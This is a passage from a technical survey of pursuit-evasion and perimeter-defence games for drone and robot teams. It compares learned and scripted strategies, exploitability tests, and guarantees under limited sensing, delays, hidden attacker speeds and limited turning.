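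The learned evader escaped the planning-based pursuers in all 50 trials. A true catch rate of 6% would still produce this result about one time in twenty, so the pursuers may be slightly better than it suggests. They are still weak for a team, because each minimises its own distance to the evader without coordinating with the other. An evader that hits a wall or the obstacle counts as caught, so the catch rates depend on how safely the evader flies as well as on how well the pursuers chase it.

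### Why a high win rate is not an equilibrium

Let $J(P,E)$ be the chance that pursuers with strategy $P$ catch an evader with strategy $E$. The pursuers can guarantee only the smallest value of $J(P,E)$ over all possible evader strategies. A catch rate of 88% against one evader shows that the guarantee is no higher than 88%, but it could be zero. The distance of a pair of strategies from equilibrium, called its exploitability, is

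$$\max_{P'}J(P',E)-\min_{E'}J(P,E').$$

This is zero exactly when $(P,E)$ is a saddle point.

Cross-play estimates exploitability by pairing strategies that did not train together. In the table above, the learned pursuers catch the learned evader 42% of the time. The catch rate falls to 0% if only the pursuers switch to planning, and rises to 88% if only the evader does. Neither side gains by switching, which is consistent with a saddle point. But a saddle point requires this to hold for every alternative strategy, and this experiment tried only one for each side.

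Gavin and Bronz tried more alternatives and ran 10,000 games for each pairing. The table gives catch rates as percentages. "Latest" means self-play against only the newest opponent, and "pool" means the training loop described above. The potential-field players follow attraction and repulsion rules.

| Pursuers | Potential-field evader | Evader trained against fixed pursuers | Latest | Pool, velocity commands | Pool |
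|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential field | 50.9 | 2.4 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Proportional navigation with repulsion | 71.9 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 59.6 | 20.0 |
| Trained against a fixed evader | 65.2 | 43.9 | 23.0 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| Latest | 69.3 | 62.5 | 50.9 | 49.4 | 22.5 |
| Pool, velocity commands | 59.0 | 70.8 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 17.7 |
| Pool | 88.1 | 91.3 | 93.3 | 76.9 | 88.4 |

Against the potential-field evader (first column), all but the pool-trained pursuers have similar catch rates, between 51% and 72%. The rates differ much more against the pool-trained evader (last column). The pursuers that trained against a fixed evader caught it in 65% of games, but caught the pool-trained evader in only 3.5%, mostly because they crashed.

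For the catch rate, the pool-trained pursuers and the evader that gives velocity commands form a saddle point of this table, because neither side can improve on the 76.9% catch rate by switching to another strategy in it. This evader often crashes, which does not count as a catch, and it survives the full 10 seconds in only 0.2% of games. The pool-trained evader is caught more often but also survives more often, in 3.4% of games. Which evader is better therefore depends on how heavily crashes are penalised. The training rewards include separate penalties for each side's crashes, so one side's gain is not always the other's loss, and a single catch rate cannot describe an equilibrium of the game the drones trained for.

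### Training a fresh opponent

A stricter test is to freeze one side's finished strategy and train a new opponent against it. Because the frozen strategy does not change, training the opponent is an ordinary optimisation problem. The frozen strategy's result against this opponent is an upper limit on what it can guarantee.

Gavin and Bronz did this with the potential-field pursuers, whose catch rate fell from 50.9% to 2.4% against a new evader. *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Llanes, Williams and colleagues, does the same in a game with a target. The defending drones can accelerate harder than the attackers, and each chases one attacker by pure pursuit or by a form of proportional navigation. The attackers learn as a team and earn points for reaching the target and for making defenders collide. The table gives the percentage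 of attackers that reached the target.

| Teams | Attackers | Pure pursuit | Proportional navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 against 2 | Trained without defenders | 14 | 11 |
| 2 against 2 | Trained against these defenders | 96.5 | 94 |
| 4 against 4 | Trained without defenders | 6 | 8 |
| 4 against 4 | Trained against these defenders | 86 | 54 |

Both defences look strong when tested only against the untrained attackers. The trained attackers beat them by luring the defenders into collisions with each other, which works because no defender knows where its teammates are. A cooperative guidance rule from earlier research got 79% of attackers through in the two-against-two game with proportional navigation, so even a scripted attack could exploit much of this weakness. Repulsion between defenders might prevent these collisions, but new attackers could then look for another weakness.

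A follow-up paper, *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Llanes, Jensen and Coogan, 2026), adds a short-range planner to the attackers' policy. The network sets the planner's goals, and the planner finds a movement the drone can physically make. The defenders still follow a fixed rule.

Training may fail to find the best reply, so a newly trained opponent can reveal a weakness in a strategy but cannot prove that there is none. In the table from Gavin and Bronz, the pursuers trained against the potential-field evader caught it in 65.2% of games, while the pool-trained pursuers caught it in 88.1% and crashed less. The evader trained against the potential-field pursuers also did slightly worse against them than the pool-trained evader did. A best reply would have done at least as well as any other strategy against the same opponent.

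Gavin and Bronz do not train a new evader against their final pursuers. The 76.9% in the table is therefore the lowest catch rate against the evaders they tried, and an evader trained against those pursuers might lower it. The learned pursuers in the ten-dimensional game have not been tested this way either.

### Losing to old opponents

In self-play, a policy can keep improving against its current opponent while getting worse against earlier ones. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure this in *AgilePE* using a game with one pursuing drone and one evader, so their results only suggest what might happen with teams. The payoff is the share of time that the pursuer keeps the evader in view, meaning within 3 metres and inside a cone 60 degrees wide.

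In one run of self-play against the latest opponent, the share of time the pursuer kept the evader in view rose from 16% to 91% after about 30,000 updates. Tang and colleagues also tested the pursuer against the evader from update 10,000. It kept that evader in view 73% of the time at update 10,000 but only 54% at the end of training. In a second run, this figure fell from 71% to 43%. The high final score against the current evader therefore did not mean the pursuer had improved overall.

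Tang and colleagues compare three ways of choosing training opponents: the latest one, a random earlier one, and an earlier one that the policy tends to lose to. Evaders trained against the latest opponent did worst against a slow scripted pursuer, which kept them in view 12% of the time, compared with 5 to 6% for the others. Yet they did best on average against learned pursuers. Testing against a scripted opponent can therefore reverse the ranking of two learned policies as well as exaggerate their strength.

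The pursuers trained against the latest opponent also had the best average, whereas Gavin and Bronz got better results with a pool of opponents. The games differ in several ways, including the number of pursuers and the payoff, and Tang and colleagues trained only twice with each method in this comparison. Neither choice of opponents is clearly better in general.

Tang and colleagues also tested three guidance rules: pure pursuit, proportional navigation and a rule that keeps the evader centred in the pursuer's view. The last performed best. When the evaders had been trained against random earlier opponents, it kept them in view 66% of the time, compared with 68%, 70% and 77% for the three learned pursuers. The learned pursuers did slightly better even though they could observe the evader only while it was in view, whereas the guidance rules always knew where it was. The smaller differences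 are well within the variation between runs.

### Comparisons with exact solutions

Comparing a learned strategy with a known solution gives a test that does not depend on the choice of opponents. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* includes a control problem that has an exact solution but no opponent. The paper's method had a mean squared error of 0.006 in 40 dimensions and 0.023 in 80, compared with 1.7 and 5.9 for an existing reinforcement learning method. In a three-dimensional problem with a single car, the learned policy's success rate was within about 0.2 percentage points of the numerical solution's.

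The same paper compares the network with a grid solver in a four-dimensional game in which a car tries to avoid a hostile pedestrian. In 20,000 simulated games, the network wrongly predicted safety 206 times and the grid solver 1,569 times. However, each method's predictions were checked against games in which both players followed that method's own strategies. A method could pass this test and still be wrong if its pedestrian played badly and its predictions were based on the same bad play. Molu and colleagues avoid this by comparing the values from *HJ-Gauss* directly with grid solutions.

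These tests involve one or two players. Researchers could extend them to teams by using the border and perimeter games, because the values of those games are known for many starting positions. For example, the border game with defenders at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), an attacker at (0, 3) and α = 0.75 has a value of 0.69. If a new attacker, trained against a frozen pair of learned defenders, got within 0.40 units of the border before capture, the defenders would be at least 0.29 units short of their equilibrium guarantee, even if they had done well against other attackers.

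### Tests on real robots

Tang and colleagues flew a learned pursuer against a learned evader ten times in a room 6 metres square, with each policy running on its own drone. No drone crashed. The pursuer kept the evader in view 64% of the time, the same as in simulations from the same starting positions, but results varied almost three times as much between flights as between simulations. The flights show that the policies work outside the simulator, but not how they compare with guidance rules in real flight.

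Llanes and colleagues used small drones to test two attackers against two defenders. The attackers first flew past the defenders, then lured them together and reached the target. Because the radio links were slow and the drones' motors limited, the researchers counted defenders as having collided when they came within 0.5 metres of each other, instead of the 0.2 metres used in the simulations. The larger distance made it easier for the attackers to lure the defenders into a collision.

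Learning can also speed up a planner instead of replacing it. In *AMBUSH* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), slower pursuers trap a faster evader among obstacles, with some hiding near corners while others drive the evader towards them. A tree search decides who hides, who drives and where each pursuer goes. A network trained in advance ranks the options and predicts their scores, so the planner need not simulate each one to the end. This raised the capture rate by 25% and shortened captures by 17%. In simulations and robot experiments, the pursuers faced evaders up to twice as fast as they were, as well as evaders steered by people. A human opponent can look for weaknesses that a scripted evader would never exploit, but a limited number of human trials cannot prove that the pursuers will always succeed.

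## Limited sensing, delay, deception and limited turning

Most of the guarantees so far assume that defenders always see every attacker, know its top speed and can change direction instantly. The one-against-one proof uses all three. The defender needs the attacker's current position and top speed to find the region that the attacker can reach first. The defender must then set off in the right direction at once to stop that region from advancing.

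### Patrollers that detect and defenders that intercept

A defender that has not detected an attacker cannot find this region, so any guarantee depends on where detection happens. Shishika, Paulos and colleagues (2019) divide the work between two teams in *Team Composition for Perimeter Defense with Patrollers and Defenders*. Evenly spaced patrollers circle outside a convex perimeter at full speed and identify any attacker that comes within a distance $r$. From then on, every defender knows where that attacker is. The defenders wait on the perimeter and intercept it alone or with a pincer move, as in the game with full information.

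The attackers see everyone and may try to slip between two patrollers. Relative to a moving patroller, an attacker can cross the patrol path at an angle of at most arcsin α, so the detection disks of two neighbours block every such course if the patrollers are at most $2r/\alpha$ apart. Patrollers twice as fast as the attackers can therefore be $4r$ apart, while stationary sensors must be within $2r$ of each other.

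More patrollers can circle farther out. With $N$ patrollers and a perimeter of length $P$, the team detects every attacker at a distance from the perimeter of at least

$$\rho=r\left(\frac{N}{\pi\alpha}-\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\right)-\frac{P}{2\pi}.$$

The square root accounts for how far inside the patrol path an attacker can get before detection.

Suppose the perimeter is 1,000 metres long, $r$ is 20 metres, the capture radius is 3 metres and α = 0.5. Any defender can then stop any attacker that the patrollers detect at least 261 metres out, even from the opposite side of the perimeter. For attackers detected closer in, let $q$ be the detection distance divided by 261 metres. A team of $N_D$ defenders guarantees

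$$\left\lfloor N_D\left(q+\frac{2\ell}{P}(1-q)\right)\right\rfloor$$

captures, where ℓ is the capture radius. The table applies these formulas to different ways of dividing 40 robots.

| Patrollers | Defenders | Detection distance (metres) | Guaranteed captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 78 | 6 |
| 26 | 14 | 155 | 8 |
| 32 | 8 | 231 | 7 |
| 35 | 5 | 269 | 5 |

If the robots always knew where the attackers were, all 40 could act as defenders and be guaranteed to stop 40 attackers that started at least 261 metres out. With limited sensing, they are guaranteed to stop only about eight. The formula for the number of captures assumes that the worst attack is for all attackers to arrive together at one point. Shishika and colleagues only sketch a proof of this.

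Defenders do not need to detect attackers if they circle close enough together to catch everyone who tries to pass. In the example this takes 85 robots, which can stop any number of attackers if each robot can catch everyone within its capture radius at once. This blind defence needs fewer robots than the two-team method when there are more than 50 attackers. With even one robot too few, it cannot guarantee stopping any attackers, because those who know the pattern can slip through a gap.

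Shishika and colleagues also choose teams when the robots' abilities depend on conditions such as the weather. In one example with two scenarios and three types of robot, the smallest team that guaranteed five captures in both scenarios had 53 patrollers of one type and 16 defenders of another. The third type was faster than the chosen defenders both on average and in its worst scenario, but the chosen type was still better because it made up for the patrollers slowing down in one of the scenarios.

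### Defenders that cannot see the attacker

Even after detection, only some defenders may be able to see the attacker. *Cooperative Target Defense under Communication and Sensing Constraints* (Maity and Pourghorban, 2024) studies this problem in a game where all defenders must reach the attacker at the same time. Defenders without sensors cannot work out a meeting point, so the team agrees on one by continually exchanging positions.

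Each defender adds together the vectors from itself to the teammates it communicates with. If it can see the attacker, it also adds the vector to the attacker. It then runs at full speed in the direction of the sum. Let $V$ be the sum of squared distances over all these links, including those to the attacker, and let $m$ be the number of defenders that can see it. If all defenders have speed 1, they capture the attacker within

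$$T=\frac{\sqrt{V_0}}{\sqrt{\lambda}-\alpha\sqrt m},$$

where $V_0$ is the starting value of $V$ and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes the links. The guarantee requires the denominator to be positive.

For four defenders who all communicate with each other, α must therefore be below 0.50 if all of them see the attacker, and below 0.46 if only one does. Losing three of the four sensors hardly changes the speed condition, but it can lengthen the chase. In one of Maity and Pourghorban's examples, the defenders start at the corners of a square with sides of 10 units, centred on the target, and α is 0.1. The time limit is 48.4 if all four see the attacker, and would be 80.5 if only the nearest one did. Both are short enough, because the attacker needs 112 time units to reach the target. In the simulation with four sensors, the defenders captured the attacker in only 14.0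 time units.

The rule does not use the attacker's speed or plan, but Maity and Pourghorban do not claim it is optimal. The speed condition is only sufficient, so the defenders may be able to catch faster attackers.

Other researchers limit the attacker's sensing as well and divide each game into phases, as in *Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders*. In *Differential Game with Geometric Formulation for Differential Systems Under Bilateral Perception Constraints* (2025), the defender stands still until the attacker enters the area that the target's sensors cover, because the defender cannot predict the attacker's path before then. *Multi-Attacker Single-Defender Target Defense in Conical Environments* treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other replies. Unlike a saddle point, the solution to such a game can depend on which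 side commits first.

### Seeing attackers late

Now suppose that the defender always sees the attacker, but τ time units late. Zhao and colleagues assume that the defender stands still until its first information arrives. If its speed is 1, the attacker can reach a point $X$ first when

$$\|X-A\|\le\alpha\,(\|X-D\|-\ell+\tau),$$

where $A$ and $D$ are the starting positions. The delay has the opposite effect to a capture radius and the same effect as time lost to a decoy. A delay of 0.5 time units exactly cancels a capture radius of 0.5 units.

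For a defender on a straight border, the delay moves each arm of the V-shaped barrier inwards by τ, so the defender can protect a narrower area. An attacker whose horizontal distance from the defender is $w$ can get across if it starts below the height

$$(w-\ell+\tau)\,\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}}.$$

At α = 0.75, each time unit of delay raises this height by 1.13 units. With the defender at (3, 0), the attacker at (0, 4) and a capture radius of 0.5, a delay of 0.5 means the defender catches the attacker at a height of 0.57 instead of 1.06.

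The original proof fails because the defender cannot react to the attacker's last τ time units of movement. But the defender can still use the inequality with its own current position and the last attacker position it has seen. The attacker is at most ατ from that old position and, if not yet captured, at least ℓ from the defender. It therefore satisfies the inequality and must be in the region. By running towards the point in the region nearest the target, the defender keeps the region from getting closer to the target, just as it would without a delay.

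Zhao and colleagues prove that the region is convex, which makes this nearest point unique, and that the resulting strategies are in equilibrium at every stage of the game. They require ατ to be less than ℓ, because otherwise a defender that reached the attacker's last seen position might still be too far away to catch it, and could trail it for ever.

In one simulation, the target has radius 0.4, α is 0.5, and both the delay and the capture radius are 0.2. Under best play, the attacker gets within 1.337 units of the target. An attacker that runs straight for the target gets within only 1.390 units. If the defender instead uses pure pursuit towards the attacker's last observed position, the attacker gets within 1.257 units, 6% closer than under best play.

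Defenders in a team also see each other with a delay, so each has to predict its teammates' current positions from their earlier ones. Even so, the capture point depends on at most two defenders. In an example where the defenders' delays are 0.3 and 0.9, the pair keeps the attacker 0.945 units from the target, compared with 0.936 and 0.800 when each defends alone.

### Hidden speeds

The border formula depends on the attacker's top speed, but a defender can observe only the attacker's current speed. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) consider one defender against two attackers who know their own top speeds. The defender tries to catch as many attackers as possible but knows only a lower limit on each one's top speed.

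Suppose the defender is at (0, 0), on the border, with attackers at (−3, 4.2) and (3, 4). The attackers' true speed ratios are 0.85 and 0.70, but both start by running at a ratio of 0.50. The table gives the capture heights from the border formula.

| Speeds in the formula | Left attacker | Right attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Observed (0.50 and 0.50) | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| True (0.85 and 0.70) | −0.67 | 0.98 |

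At the attackers' observed speeds, the defender could catch either one, and would catch the left one farther from the border, but at their true speeds it can catch only the right one. If the defender goes left while both attackers run slowly towards their best crossing points, then after 0.8 time units the formula gives −0.30 and −0.21 at the true speeds, and both attackers can speed up and cross. A defender that knew the true speeds would have gone right and caught one of them.

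The border formula gives zero at the critical speeds, which are 0.81 for the left attacker and 0.80 for the right. Wu and colleagues prove that the better choice of first target depends on the hidden speeds exactly when both lower limits are below the critical speeds.

The defender may try to wait for more information by moving so that neither critical speed falls. This can be impossible if the directions that guard against the two attackers are too far apart. In the example, the defender would have to run west to guard against one attacker and east to guard against the other. Wu and colleagues show that the defender must then take a risk, while the attackers can bluff without any, because they can switch to full speed before their slow running lets the defender catch both. In numerical maps with the defender and one attacker fixed, the attackers can bluff this way from a substantial part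 of the second attacker's possible positions.

Wu and colleagues do not derive a best reply for the defender. A defender that knows an upper limit on each attacker's speed can use that limit in the formula, since a strategy that stops a fast attacker also stops a slower one. A team of defenders can do the same when it draws its matching graph. The bluff then does not affect the guarantee, but the graph may have fewer winning pairs than the true speeds would allow.

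A lone defender without such a limit can choose an attacker at random and treat its speed as just below the critical value. If only one of the two attackers is slow enough to catch, the defender then has an even chance of stopping it. A fixed choice can fail completely; for instance, if the true speeds in the example were swapped, a defender that always started with the attacker on the right would also fail to stop either one.

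*Perimeter Defense with Multi-Robot Systems* (Chen, 2024) studies perimeter defence against an adversary that manipulates the defenders' information, as well as strategies for very large teams.

### Defenders that cannot turn sharply

A wheeled robot or fixed-wing aircraft may lose to a slower opponent because it is facing the wrong way. For example, with a defender at (3, 0), an attacker at (0, 4) and α = 0.75, the defender wins under simple motion by heading west. But if it starts out facing east and has a minimum turning radius of 0.25 units, it loses. The attacker can reach the border at (−4.54, 0) after 8.06 time units. The defender would get there after 7.54 under simple motion, but its U-turn delays it until 8.34. With this initial heading, the defender loses if its minimum turning radius is above about 0.17 units.

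Limited turning can also make a defender overshoot when a nearby attacker sidesteps. This is the difficulty in Isaacs's homicidal chauffeur game. *Finite-Time Capture by a Dubins Pursuer Against Unknown Evader Strategies* (Patra, Jha and Hota, 2026) gives a steering rule for a pursuer modelled as a Dubins vehicle, which moves at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius κ. Its game has no target to protect.

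Let θ be the angle between the pursuer's heading and the direction of the evader. The distance between the players changes at a rate of at most $\alpha-\cos\theta$, so the evader can stop it from shrinking only while θ is at least arccos α. The pursuer therefore has to bring θ below this value and keep it there. At distance $s$, it turns towards the evader at the rate

$$\frac{\sin\theta}{s}+k\theta.$$

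The first term cancels the change in θ that the pursuer's own movement causes, and the second reduces θ. Before capture, the evader can still increase θ by running sideways, but at a rate of at most α/ℓ, so θ settles at or below $\alpha/(k\ell)$.

A larger $k$ improves the pursuer's aim but requires sharper turns. A suitable $k$ exists if

$$\frac{\ell}{\kappa}>1+\frac{\pi\alpha}{\sqrt{2(1-\alpha)}}.$$

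For this rule, it is therefore sufficient that the capture radius is more than 1.50 times the turning radius at α = 0.2, 2.57 times at α = 0.5 and 4.33 times at α = 0.75. Another rule may work with a smaller ratio.

For example, let ℓ = 1, κ = 0.25 and α = 0.5, with the evader starting 10 units directly behind the pursuer. With the largest allowed $k$, the rule guarantees capture within 34.3 time units. A pursuer that could turn instantly would need at most 18 time units.

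The same $k$ works against every evader with a speed ratio below about 0.72, so this pursuer does not need to know the evader's speed. Patra and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result for the homicidal chauffeur game, where an evader can prolong the chase by moving slowly at first to mislead a pursuer that estimates its speed. Their own guarantee limits the time to capture but not the location, so it does not ensure that a target is protected.

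*Multiplayer Homicidal Chauffeur Reach-Avoid Games* studies teams of vehicles with limited turning that defend a convex target against attackers with simple motion. It uses the same egg-shaped region around each attacker as for a defender with a capture radius. A defender with simple motion can protect the target if this region starts clear of it. A defender with limited turning also needs a safety margin, because the region can advance while the defender is still turning towards the point of the region nearest the target.

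For one defender against one attacker, the proof requires α to be below 1/3, and

$$\frac{\ell}{\kappa}>c=1+\frac{\alpha\,(3+4\alpha-3\alpha^2)}{(1-\alpha)^2(1-3\alpha)}.$$

The gap between the region and the target must also be larger than

$$\frac{2\pi\alpha\,\ell}{(1-\alpha)\,(\ell/\kappa-c)}.$$

The defender turns as sharply as possible until it faces the nearest point, then steers to keep facing that point as it moves.

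At α = 0.2, the capture radius must be more than 3.88 times the turning radius, compared with 1.50 times for capture without a target. If it is five times the turning radius, the initial gap must be more than 1.40 capture radii. If it is ten times, a gap of 0.26 capture radii is enough. The required ratio grows without limit as α approaches 1/3.

The same paper proves that if a larger group can keep the overlap of its regions clear of the target, then one or two of its members can do so without the others. An integer program assigns these individuals and pairs to as many attackers as possible, and the defenders solve it again at intervals during play.

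This guarantees a number of captures against any attacker strategy, but it is not an equilibrium. The conditions are only sufficient, so the defenders may also win from positions that do not meet them. The paper also does not show that attackers can prevent further captures. The defenders must know each attacker's maximum speed, current speed and heading, so the guarantee does not directly apply when defenders have delayed information or attackers have hidden speeds.
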